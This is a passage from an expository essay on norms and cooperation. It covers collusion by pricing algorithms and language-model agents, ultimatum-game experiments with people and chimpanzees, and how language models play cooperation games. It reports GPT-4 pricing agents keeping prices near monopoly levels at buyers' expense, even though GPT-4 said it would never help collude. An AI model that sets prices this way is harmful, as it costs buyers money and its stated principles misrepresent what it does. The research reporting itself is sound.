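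Each program had data only on prices and its own profits, not on the other firm's costs. Yet when one firm had lower costs, the firm with higher costs got a disproportionate share of the gains from collusion. If two managers had arranged this, we might suspect the one with lower costs of generosity, or at least of wanting to seem fair. The result is a reason to be careful about inferring motives from behaviour.

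### Language models and petrol stations

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, so they are poorly suited to setting prices in a real shop. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same market for only 300 rounds. In each round, a model received its costs, up to 100 rounds of price history, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also a program.

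Pairs of GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The wording of their instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that profit was the goal, while another pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Agents given the first version charged more, and their profits came close to those of a monopolist. When asked, they also agreed that a lower price usually sells more, so they weren't simply unaware of it.

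Price wars rarely came up in the models' notes, and most mentions were warnings against them. To find out whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced the notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Since both changes removed the rest of the notes, the opposite effects must come from the content of the sentences. The effects are small, though, so the notes explain only part of the high prices.

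Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that these agents track incentives. Fish and colleagues told the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make retaliation less of a threat and collusion harder to sustain. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without this instruction, and the notes mentioned price wars more often. Only 12 runs used the new instruction, but the result suggests that the high prices didn't come from the models working out what was profitable. Fish and colleagues consider it possible that the models picked up a general habit of avoiding price wars from their training data.

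In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, and again found high prices, averaging 1.79. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of each of several products to sell ended up dividing the market between themselves.

Language models are a less clear case, because they may have some idea of fairness. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered no and described coordinated pricing as illegal and unethical. Yet pairs of GPT-4 agents had kept prices high, so a merchant who relied on that answer would have been misled. Although the model could state the rule, the pricing agents may never have treated their own prices as collusion.

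Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely say what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They identified probable users from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as a user if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

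Stations that did well might have been more likely to buy the software. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help pay for the software. They estimated that adoption raised profit margins by roughly 15 per cent. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, which suggests that the software affects competition and doesn't just help stations predict demand.

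The clearest evidence comes from markets with only two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted a pricing algorithm. An earlier article by two of the researchers, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), puts the increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station adopted. Once all the stations in a market had adopted, they were more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with one of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Calvano's programs behaved similarly. But nobody outside the firms has seen the algorithms, so the researchers can't tell whether the stations' programs learned to retaliate or competing stations were using the same software.

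### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Cooperation between two sellers can harm buyers, whom the payoff table leaves out. If both sellers in the simulated market charge 1.79 instead of the competitive 1.47, they make 82 of 100 potential sales per round instead of 94. The standard formulas for this market imply that the sellers' combined profit rises by about 20 points, while buyers lose about 28, partly by paying more and partly by going without. Mutual cooperation is neither efficient nor equal once we count the buyers, though it is both for the sellers alone. It is inefficient because everyone could be better off if the sellers charged the competitive price and the buyers compensated them.

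Competition law in most countries forbids competitors to agree on high prices, but doesn't forbid high prices themselves. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities look for explicit communication because they can rarely be certain that collusion caused a high price, and because they can't observe the rules that human managers follow. If two managers each keep prices high because they expect the other to retaliate against a price cut, they are usually within the law. Regulators have tolerated this partly because people find it hard to sustain without talking.

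Pricing programs may be able to collude more easily than people, and they leave no emails or minutes of meetings. In most places, a company doesn't break competition law just by adopting pricing software on its own. The law in effect requires an understanding between competitors, but buyers' losses depend only on what the competitors do. A program that responds to incentives can therefore harm buyers without any understanding for a court to find.

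Antitrust law is easier to apply when competitors share a supplier whose software pools their data, because the supplier then acts as a go-between. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits in the United States against RealPage, claiming that landlords had used its rental pricing software to coordinate rents.

A court can't test how a manager would have acted against slightly different competitors, but Calvano and colleagues point out that it could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated market. An investigator could make a simulated rival cut its price and see whether the algorithm starts a price war. The result would be hard to interpret, because firms in a competitive market also respond to price cuts, and a cut may reflect lower costs rather than a breach of an implicit bargain. Banning firms from matching a rival's lower price would hurt the buyers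 the ban was meant to protect.

Language models make such tests less conclusive, because small changes in wording can change their prices, and no line of code contains the pricing rule. Several merchants could use them in good faith and still end up with collusive prices. One answer is to hold firms responsible anyway. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said in a 2026 speech, "'The model did it' is not compliance." In 2018, Germany's Monopoly Commission suggested that, if evidence of such collusion grew, firms accused of anti-competitive conduct might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed, and that software suppliers might share the liability. Both proposals would make the law depend less on intent.

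### Learning to obey and to punish

None of these programs treats a high price as an obligation to its competitor. Other researchers have tried to build agents that learn norms. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes learning agents that gathered berries in a simulated landscape. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so agents that learned from rewards had trouble linking their illness to the berry.

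The agents were better at avoiding the poisonous berry when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished anyone who ate it. Punishment comes sooner after the act than illness does, so it is easier to learn from. Koster and colleagues then added a taboo against a harmless berry. This "silly rule" made agents miss out on food and spend effort on pointless punishments, but it improved the group's overall results because such rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

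These agents do more than a Q-learning seller, since they also punish other agents' offences. But the experimenters decided what was taboo, and in work of this kind they also have to give the agents a reason to punish, such as a reward. An agent that avoids the harmless berry because others will punish it for eating it is incentive-tracking. It doesn't need to know that the berry is harmless, or that useful rules differ from silly ones.

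Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave their agents explicit rules to reason about. The agents collected apples beside a river, and the apples grew more slowly as the river became polluted, so somebody had to spend time cleaning it. The rules included "don't take apples from someone else's territory" and "if you're a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty". A newcomer watched three experienced agents and tried to work out which of 68 possible rules they were following.

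The newcomer looks for behaviour that would make little sense without a rule. Suppose it first gives the territory rule a probability of 5 per cent, then sees an agent walk past apples on someone else's land. If this is four times as likely when the rule holds, the probability rises to about 17 per cent. After five such observations, it is about 98 per cent. The newcomer then treats the rule as real and follows it.

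Newcomers learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from punishment can need millions. Groups with rules gathered more apples in total, and fewer of their fields dried out. Newcomers had more trouble learning the rule that farmers must pay their cleaners. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so newcomers tended to conclude no such rule existed.

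More often, the newcomers inferred rules that didn't exist. When the experienced agents followed five rules, the newcomer usually found about 83 per cent of them by the end, but only about 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. For example, agents came to believe that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. Nobody moved in those conditions because regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting that dirty. The newcomers mistook a regularity for a norm, which is the mistake Westra and colleagues warn about in the case of animals at a water source.

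Rules could outlast the agents that started them. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave agents limited lifespans and replaced the dead with novices, a prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river tended to disappear, even when agents lived 600 steps, because novices saw few examples of them. Three agents that all started without rules also came to agree on some, many of them silly.

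The agents in these experiments complied because their designers subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it broke a rule it believed in. No agent punished another. In the swap, a norm that cost defectors 3 points made cooperation stable. If an agent weights that penalty by *p*, the probability it assigns to the rule, and its partner sends, it gets 3 by sending and 5 − 3*p* by keeping, so it sends if it is at least two-thirds sure of the rule.

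This comes closer to norm-guidance than anything a pricing algorithm does. The agent represents a rule, assumes that it applies to everyone, and follows it to its own disadvantage even though nobody will punish a breach. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use "norm" to mean a rule that nearly all agents follow nearly all the time. An agent that believes in one has what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. It has no belief about what others think it ought to do, and it doesn't object when another agent breaks the rule. The agent learns the content of the rules, but its motive for following them is a number that the designers chose, much like Volkov's *d*. Koster's agents instead learn a motive for obeying rules whose content the designers fixed.

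### Whose rules count?

Real groups often have more than one source of rules, and some have official rules that nobody follows. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model agents could identify which rules a group enforces. In their fruit-harvesting game, one or more institutions announced which behaviour was acceptable, and the other agents either punished according to one institution's rules or ignored all the announcements. Agents with an added component for tracking punishments identified the authoritative institution faster than ordinary language-model agents, and were better at ignoring an institution that had no authority.

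An institution of this kind works like the traffic light in a correlated equilibrium. It gives everyone a list of the acts that others will punish, so nobody gains by relying on a different list. To use the list, an agent only needs to know that it predicts the punishments. The agent doesn't have to think that the institution has any right to make rules.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes that AI systems need "normative competence", a term from Gillian Hadfield's 2025 work. It defines this as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust accordingly. Usefully, engineers can test for this ability. But if a price war counts as a sanction, Calvano's programs come close to meeting the definition, since they learned not to cut prices because cuts led to price wars. The essay also calls for AI systems to help enforce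 rules, and the programs did that too, at the buyers' expense. So we can't infer from competence in this sense that the rules are worth following, or that the agent cares about anyone they affect.

Anagnou and Salge make a broader criticism of attempts to build norms into language-model agents. When researchers supply explicit rules, a component that checks behaviour against social expectations, or rewards and penalties in the prompt, their experiments can show whether the design works but reveal little about which norms the models would produce on their own. Anagnou and Salge propose finding out what language models already act as if they care about, which may include things picked up from human writing during training.

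## Experiments with people and animals

A Q-learning program has no reason to turn down a profit just because its competitor earns more. People often turn down money for this kind of reason, and economists use the *ultimatum game* to study when they do. One player, the proposer, receives a sum and offers a share to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

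Suppose the sum is 10 points and offers must be whole numbers. A responder who cares only about points gains by accepting any offer above zero, so a proposer who knows this never needs to offer more than 1. Other divisions can be Nash equilibria. If the responder's strategy is to refuse anything below 5, the proposer's best response is to offer 5, and the responder loses nothing by this strategy as long as the proposer complies. But the threat isn't credible, because a responder who refuses an offer of 1 point gives up that point. The usual self-interested standard therefore excludes such threats.

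People don't play like this. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent and responders routinely refuse offers below 20 per cent, according to the summary in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007). Only the responders are clearly acting against their own interests. If responders always accept 5 points out of 10 but refuse 2 more than three times in eight, a selfish proposer does better to offer 5 than 2. A sense of fairness therefore makes responders fail the standard of self-interest whenever they refuse an offer, but it also helps to get them better offers. In an anonymous game, those better offers depend on the reputation of responders in general, so a responder who never refused anything would benefit just as much.

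Experimenters can separate generosity from fear of refusal by taking away the responder's right to refuse. In this *dictator game*, people still give more than a purely self-interested person would, but less than in the ultimatum game. Offers also depend on where people live. *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) mentions the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales together and offer 58 per cent on average. The Hadza of Tanzania make the lowest offers of any population studied, and responders often refuse them. Yet the Hadza share food in daily life, partly because they fear ostracism, and that fear may affect them less in an experiment.

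### The same offer with different alternatives

A responder who refuses 2 points out of 10 may simply dislike getting less than the other player. To find out whether anything else matters, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, gave proposers a choice of two offers. One was always 8/2, with 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other varied from game to game. Responders refused the 8/2 offer at different rates depending on the alternative.

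We can compare the results with Rabin's model, which assigns a kindness of −½ to the less generous of two offers, +½ to the more generous one, and 0 to an offer made without a real choice.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Kindness of offering 8/2 | How often people refused 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −½ | most often |
| 2/8 | −½ | less often |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 0 | less often still |
| 10/0 | +½ | hardly ever |

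In all four games, a responder facing the 8/2 offer can either accept 2 points and leave the proposer with 8, or refuse and leave both with nothing. If she cared only about these outcomes, she would refuse equally often in every game, even if she hated inequality. But the proposer's excuse for offering 8/2 differs between games. A proposer who could have split the points equally has no excuse. If the only alternative was 10/0, the proposer can say that 8/2 was the better offer for the responder. If the alternative was 2/8, the proposer would have had to give up 6 points to be generous, which is more than most of us would expect of a stranger.

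Responders therefore seem to react to the reasons for an offer as well as to its size. But some people refused 8/2 even when the proposer had no choice, so intentions can't be the whole explanation. Rabin's model predicts they would take the 2 points. It also assigns the 8/2 offer the same kindness in the first two games, although people refused it more often in the first. Falk and colleagues conclude that their data fit models that combine intentions with a concern for how the money is divided, but not models that include only one of these.

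Nobody has yet found a formula that describes these reactions satisfactorily. In *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, Hinz and Nicklisch (2015) tested two leading models of reciprocity on nearly 500 people in twelve games of this kind, and found major differences between the models' predictions and people's behavior.

An economist could still define the responders' payoffs to include the alternatives. That would make refusing 8/2 a best response, but the economist would be conceding that the points don't explain the refusals. A programmer could also write a responder that looks up the alternative in a table and refuses with the right probability. Such a program would match the people in all four games, but we would need a fifth game to test whether it could recognise a new excuse.

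### When others don't do what they should

Falk's responders were reacting to other people's conduct. Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, instead studied people deciding how fairly to behave themselves. They used the dictator game, in which nobody can punish a selfish choice by refusing it. They shifted the dictators' expectations towards either selfishness or fairness, and examined what dictators did when their empirical and normative expectations conflicted.

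When what dictators expected others to do conflicted with what they expected others to approve of, only the first significantly predicted their own choices. Bicchieri's own theory holds that people need both expectations to follow a norm. The result fits that theory at least where dictators learn that others approve of sharing but don't share. A dictator who keeps the money in that case may think that the norm has lapsed.

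The result gives less support to the idea that people treat norms as binding. A norm-guided driver would stop at a red light even if everyone else drove through, but many of these dictators apparently wouldn't follow a norm that others ignored. Some of them may resemble the driver who brakes only because the car in front did. The dictators' beliefs about approval had no significant effect, so we shouldn't hold programs to a standard that we only imagine people meet, though such beliefs may still matter in other settings.

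### Chimpanzees with raisins

Jensen and colleagues adapted Falk's four games for 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig to test whether our closest living relatives share our objection to unfair offers. The proposer and responder sat in adjacent cages in front of two sliding trays. Each tray held one dish of raisins for each animal. The proposer chose a tray by pulling it halfway towards the cages. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or refuse by doing nothing for a minute.

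| Alternative to 8/2 | Proposers who chose 8/2 | Responders who refused 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 39 of 52 | 2 of 39 |
| 2/8 | 45 of 52 | 3 of 45 |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 53 of 53 | 6 of 53 |
| 10/0 | 29 of 54 | 4 of 29 |

The responders accepted nearly everything except offers of zero, and the alternative made no clear difference. If anything, they refused 8/2 most often when the alternative was 10/0, which is when people hardly ever refuse it. They also seemed calm, throwing tantrums or making displays in less than 2 per cent of trials. In an earlier study, the same animals had done so 40 per cent of the time when they had food taken away from them.

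Jensen and colleagues checked whether the chimpanzees understood the task. When tested alone, they could pick the tray with more food on the partner's side and then walk through an open door to collect it. But other results suggest they didn't fully understand the task. Responders accepted 14 of 25 offers of zero, and in a separate test they sometimes pulled the rod even though it brought them no food.

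The proposers weren't very good at maximising either. When they could choose between 8/2 and 10/0, they chose 10/0 almost half the time. Responders often refused 10/0, so it earned proposers an average of 5.6 raisins, compared with 6.9 for 8/2. A proposer that maximised its raisins would have learned to leave two for its partner, without any thought of fairness. These proposers apparently had trouble telling the two options apart, since they also failed to do so reliably when tested separately.

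### Chimpanzees with tokens

Proctor and colleagues thought that the trays might have hidden what chimpanzees can do. The apparatus was complicated, the sight of food may have triggered an impulse to pull, and an animal could refuse only by waiting. People also accepted most offers when Smith and Silberberg made them wait in order to refuse one.

The new experiment used tokens instead of a visible choice of food. A proposer could choose a token worth three banana slices for each animal or a token worth five slices for itself and one for its partner. It passed the token to the responder, who could accept the offer by returning the token to the experimenter or refuse by holding on to it for 30 seconds. For comparison, the same proposers also chose tokens in a preference test, with a partner who could not affect the outcome.

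| Pair | Equal token, passive partner | Equal token, ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| KT and GA | 13% | 58% |
| LA and SH | 0% | 71% |
| MS and RT | 17% | 67% |
| SH and LA | 14% | 92% |

All four proposers chose the equal token more often when they needed the responder's cooperation. Proctor and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with children aged two to seven, using stickers as rewards. The children preferred the selfish token when alone, but showed no preference when they needed a partner to return the token.

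Yet no chimpanzee or child ever refused to return a token, so a purely selfish proposer would have done best to pick the selfish token every time. It would choose the equal token only if it expected its partner to refuse the selfish one more than 40 per cent of the time. Proctor and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees may have anticipated trouble, because in everyday life those that don't share food are more likely to face threats and tantrums. In one pair, the responder spat water at the proposer three times and hit the mesh between them twice.

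### What the two experiments show

Bueno-Guerra, Völter and colleagues, in *Bargaining in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, review several objections to the token experiment. Responders had little reason to refuse, because the experimenter held out a hand for the token and every offer was worth something. Proposers passed the token to their partner in the ultimatum game but to the experimenter in the preference test, so the two conditions differed in more than the partner's power to refuse. Joseph Henrich and Joan Silk also pointed out that some proposers' choices in the ultimatum game didn't differ significantly from chance. By the original count, this was true of two of the four pairs. If passing the token to another animal simply confused a proposer, its choices would have moved towards 50 per cent, which would look like greater fairness.

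The critics of the tray experiment also have a smaller point. The chimpanzees accepted more than half of the zero offers, which seems odd for a rational maximiser. Henrich and Silk reply that an animal that gets nothing either way has no reason to prefer refusing. If so, we should expect it to accept zero about half the time.

Bueno-Guerra and colleagues tested four pairs of chimpanzees in both the dictator and ultimatum games, using a new apparatus on which refusing took only 15 seconds. The proposer chose between two options. One always gave the proposer six pieces of food and the responder none, while the other gave the responder three or nine pieces and sometimes left the proposer with five instead of six. Responders accepted every offer above zero. Proposers tended to choose the options that gave their partners more, even in the dictator game, especially when they lost no food by doing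 so. In the ultimatum game, they became less generous over time, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned to avoid refusals. Bueno-Guerra and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees are "generous rational maximizers". An animal can be both, since it can like giving food away without objecting to a small share.

Chimpanzees and bonobos do refuse unequal offers when they have an alternative, as Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) found in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*. Proposers in that experiment also tended to make fairer offers. In Nash's bargaining solution, too, a side gets more when it has a better fallback, and neither side needs an idea of fairness. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) had two proposers compete for a responder who could accept only one offer.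 The proposers raised their offers over the trials, much as competing buyers bid up a price.

Even if the token experiment is right about what chimpanzees do, it doesn't establish their motives. Proctor, Brosnan and de Waal (2013) themselves say in *How Fairly do Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game?* that both humans and chimpanzees behaved fairly, but that it is harder to say why. So far, there is better evidence that apes respond to a partner's bargaining power than that they object to unfairness.

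### Do animals have norms?

An animal could be indifferent to unequal shares and still follow other norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave groups of vervet monkeys a preference for either blue or pink corn. Monkeys that later moved to a group with the opposite preference switched colours, even though both kinds of corn were available. The groups had coordinated on different colours, much as countries drive on different sides of the road.

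But a driver who picks the wrong side risks a crash, and it isn't clear that a vervet loses anything by eating the wrong corn. The newcomers may have assumed that the locals knew which corn was good. In that case the pattern wouldn't be a norm even on Westra and colleagues' broad definition, because other monkeys' reactions wouldn't be maintaining it. A zoo provides slightly better evidence of such reactions. Two female chimpanzees joined a group whose females walked awkwardly with crossed arms. One newcomer took up the walk and later seemed better integrated than the other, who didn't. With only two animals, we can't tell whether the walk helped her fit in or she was more sociable to begin with.

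Some researchers accept only third-party punishment as evidence of a norm. An animal that attacks the one that took its food may just want the food back, but a bystander that attacks the thief seems to be objecting to theft. The evidence that animals do this is mixed at best. Perhaps the clearest case is the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off larger "client" fish. Cleaners prefer the client's mucus, and males chase away females that bite clients to get it. But the male may be protecting his own food supply, since a bitten client can leave.

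A broader definition of norms includes more cases than many philosophers would like. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat any cricket that falls behind, so the reactions of others keep them marching. Westra and colleagues accept that such a pattern may be a norm, and say that norms can come from very simple dispositions.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an animal can act for a moral reason without grasping it as one. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, says that moral agents must be able to step back from their motives and ask whether they ought to act on them. Mark Rowlands thinks this requirement is too strict. Suppose a rat pulls a drowning companion out of the water because the companion's distress has made it distressed too. If the distress of others reliably affects the rat this way and makes it help them, then on his account the rat helps because something bad is happening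 to its companion, and it doesn't need to think about badness to do so. We often praise people who jump into a river to save a child without expecting them to have examined their motives first.

This is a plausible account of kindness, but it doesn't extend easily to fairness. One rat can catch another's distress, but unfairness depends on comparing what each animal gets. Capuchin monkeys seemed to make such a comparison in an experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal. Monkeys that received cucumber while a partner received a grape became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. But a monkey that expected a grape might be disappointed to get cucumber whatever its partner received. Even the rat isn't norm-guided like the driver at the red light, because it doesn't expect other rats to help. It is more like a driver who stops out of concern for pedestrians.

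### A group with a supposed AI member

In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested whether people treat a machine in their group as a partner to whom the usual norms apply. The 236 participants played in groups of four, each with three people and a simple program. Some groups believed that the program was human, and others that it was an AI. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round.

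In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The account grew by half, and the four members then split it equally, so each token a player put in returned only 0.375 tokens to that player. This made the game a four-player prisoner's dilemma. A player who cared only about tokens would contribute nothing, but if everyone contributed everything, each would end up with 150 tokens instead of 100.

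Labelling one group member as an AI rather than a human made almost no difference to how much people cooperated, although Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that people would cooperate less. Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens in both conditions and fell to about 30 to 40 by the end. In the main statistical model, contributions were about one token higher with the human label, which is well within the range of chance, and a true difference of more than about four tokens is unlikely given the data. People gave more if they or the others had given more in the previous round. After the game, both groups had similar views of how much one ought to contribute, and about half of each cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma.

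The comparison of labels is a fair test because the experimenters assigned them at random. The claim that cooperation depended on the group's behaviour has weaker support. The experimenters controlled only one member's behaviour, and people did not contribute significantly more when that member always gave everything than when it always gave nothing. People did follow the others' earlier contributions, but this is a correlation. One likely reason for the weak effect is that participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth member had given. For the same reason, they couldn't have singled out the supposed AI for worse treatment.

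Every group included a program, even when participants believed all the members were human, so the experiment compares beliefs about a partner, not all-human groups with mixed ones. About a fifth of participants doubted what they were told about their group, but excluding them didn't change the main result. The program never spoke, and it didn't adapt to individual participants.

People may be less cooperative when there are no other humans to benefit. Makovi and colleagues reported in 2025 that people cooperated less in groups where they believed all their partners were machines. Cooperation with machines rose when players could punish each other, but it reached the level of human groups only when they could also reward each other.

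## How language models play cooperation games

The supposed AI in Mutzner's groups was a simple program that followed a fixed rule. A language model needs no such rule, since an experimenter can describe a game to it in words and ask it to choose. Experimenters often include a goal in the description, such as maximising the model's own points, but some only list the payoffs. If a model defects after being told to maximise its points, this shows that it can work out which choice earns more points, but not what it would have chosen without that instruction.

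### A single round

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, the older GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B on four games. They ran Gemini both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making six players, and told each to maximise its own points. One game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Another was a three-player game with a shared pot, like the one Mutzner's participants played. In a third, the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who can share the proceeds or keep them.

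The traveller's dilemma takes more steps to solve. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, either could get 6 instead of 5 by naming 4. If both name 4, either could get 5 by naming 3, and so on until both name 2.

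Every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time in all four games. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it contributed to the shared pot only about a fifth of the time. Sometimes it identified one action as dominant and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma for nine models, including GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. GPT-4o was again the only exception.

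The newer models play these games correctly by the standard of best response. A one-line program that defects also meets that standard, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. On average, CoopEval's six players got only 7 per cent of what they would have gained if everyone had cooperated.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in ways that can make cooperation stable among selfish players:

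- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with a continuation probability of 0.8, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In one version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation.* A player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan is public, such as "cooperate if both players have delegated, otherwise defect".
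- *Contracts.* Players can agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

A mediator with this plan works much like Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself. Contracts can do even more, because they can make sending the better choice whatever the partner does. Suppose both traders in the swap agree that anyone who keeps their book while the partner sends theirs must pay the partner 3 points. The cheat then ends up with 2 points and the victim with 3. Sending now brings 3 points instead of 2 if the partner sends, and 3 instead of 1 if the partner keeps. Guilt worth 3 points left mutual defection stable because it didn't compensate the victim.

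In theory, each of the four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but their results differed a lot. The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0 per cent (everyone defects) to 100 per cent (everyone cooperates).

| Mechanism | Six models in equal numbers | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
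| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually abandon the models that earn less. It starts with equal numbers of each model and applies replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection removes the more cooperative GPT-4o and lowers everyone's payoffs. With a mechanism, selection removes the models that can't use it, and cooperation becomes nearly universal. The models learn nothing, since only their shares of the population change.

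The models themselves had to write the mediators' plans and the contracts, then vote on them. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and in most of the games at least one won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why, before selection, mediation did worse than contracts.

None of this requires an agent to care about its partners. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" and chose the mechanisms because they should work even on purely self-interested players.

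### The reasons the models gave

GPT-5.2 checked the models' written reasoning for 15 possible justifications. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. Conforming to a social norm and disliking inequality almost never came up. In the single-round games, only a few answers from Gemini mentioned anything like trust or the welfare of the group.

The models had instructions to maximise their points, so we should expect them to explain their choices in terms of points, which makes them look like incentive-tracking agents. Their written reasoning may also leave out part of what caused those choices.

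Some of the models' behaviour fits the stated reasons badly. In the reputation games, they cooperated less when the continuation probability was higher, although a longer future gives a selfish player more reason to protect its record. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. An agent calculating which choice would maximise its payoff should have done the opposite in the first case, and probably in the second. In the repeated games, the models behaved much the same at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but this is less suspicious because permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma at any probability above 0.5.

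### Giving to a shared pot

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) didn't give their models a goal. They described the rules and payoffs and asked for a decision with an explanation. But as Anagnou and Salge point out, the prompt called the task a public goods game, a phrase that probably appears in the models' training data.

Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. Agents could choose between a group without sanctions and one in which members could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the members split it equally. If all seven shared a pot, an agent got back only 0.23 of each token it gave. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone gave everything, and 40 if nobody gave anything.

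| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The top four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Llama gave 94 per cent of its tokens, the other ordinary models gave about 70 per cent, and the reasoning models gave between 27 and 63 per cent.

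Whether the reasoning models played badly depends on the standard. Giving nothing is the Nash equilibrium, and o1-mini's groups drifted towards it, earning 39.8 tokens, almost exactly the equilibrium payoff. o1-mini therefore came close to stability but was inefficient, and Llama did roughly the reverse. The o3-mini agents at low and medium settings met neither standard. They gave about 10 tokens round after round, too much for a selfish player and too little for an efficient group, although this treated everyone equally.

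The agents' explanations match their choices, but some agents may cooperate because of faulty reasoning. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct. A Llama agent gave all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This is a mistake unless other agents' rewards make up for the tokens it gives away, a possibility the agent did mention. It may therefore have contributed as much because it miscalculated its payoff as out of any concern for the group.

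Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't naturally lead to cooperation, which seems right. It is less clear that reasoning made these models selfish. The reasoning models differ from the ordinary ones in other ways too, and o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more, though only one run used the high reasoning setting. In CoopEval, Gemini and Qwen, which aren't reasoning models, also defected, at least when instructed to maximise their points.

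The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the human experiment that this one copied, participants punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished.

### Grudges and taking turns

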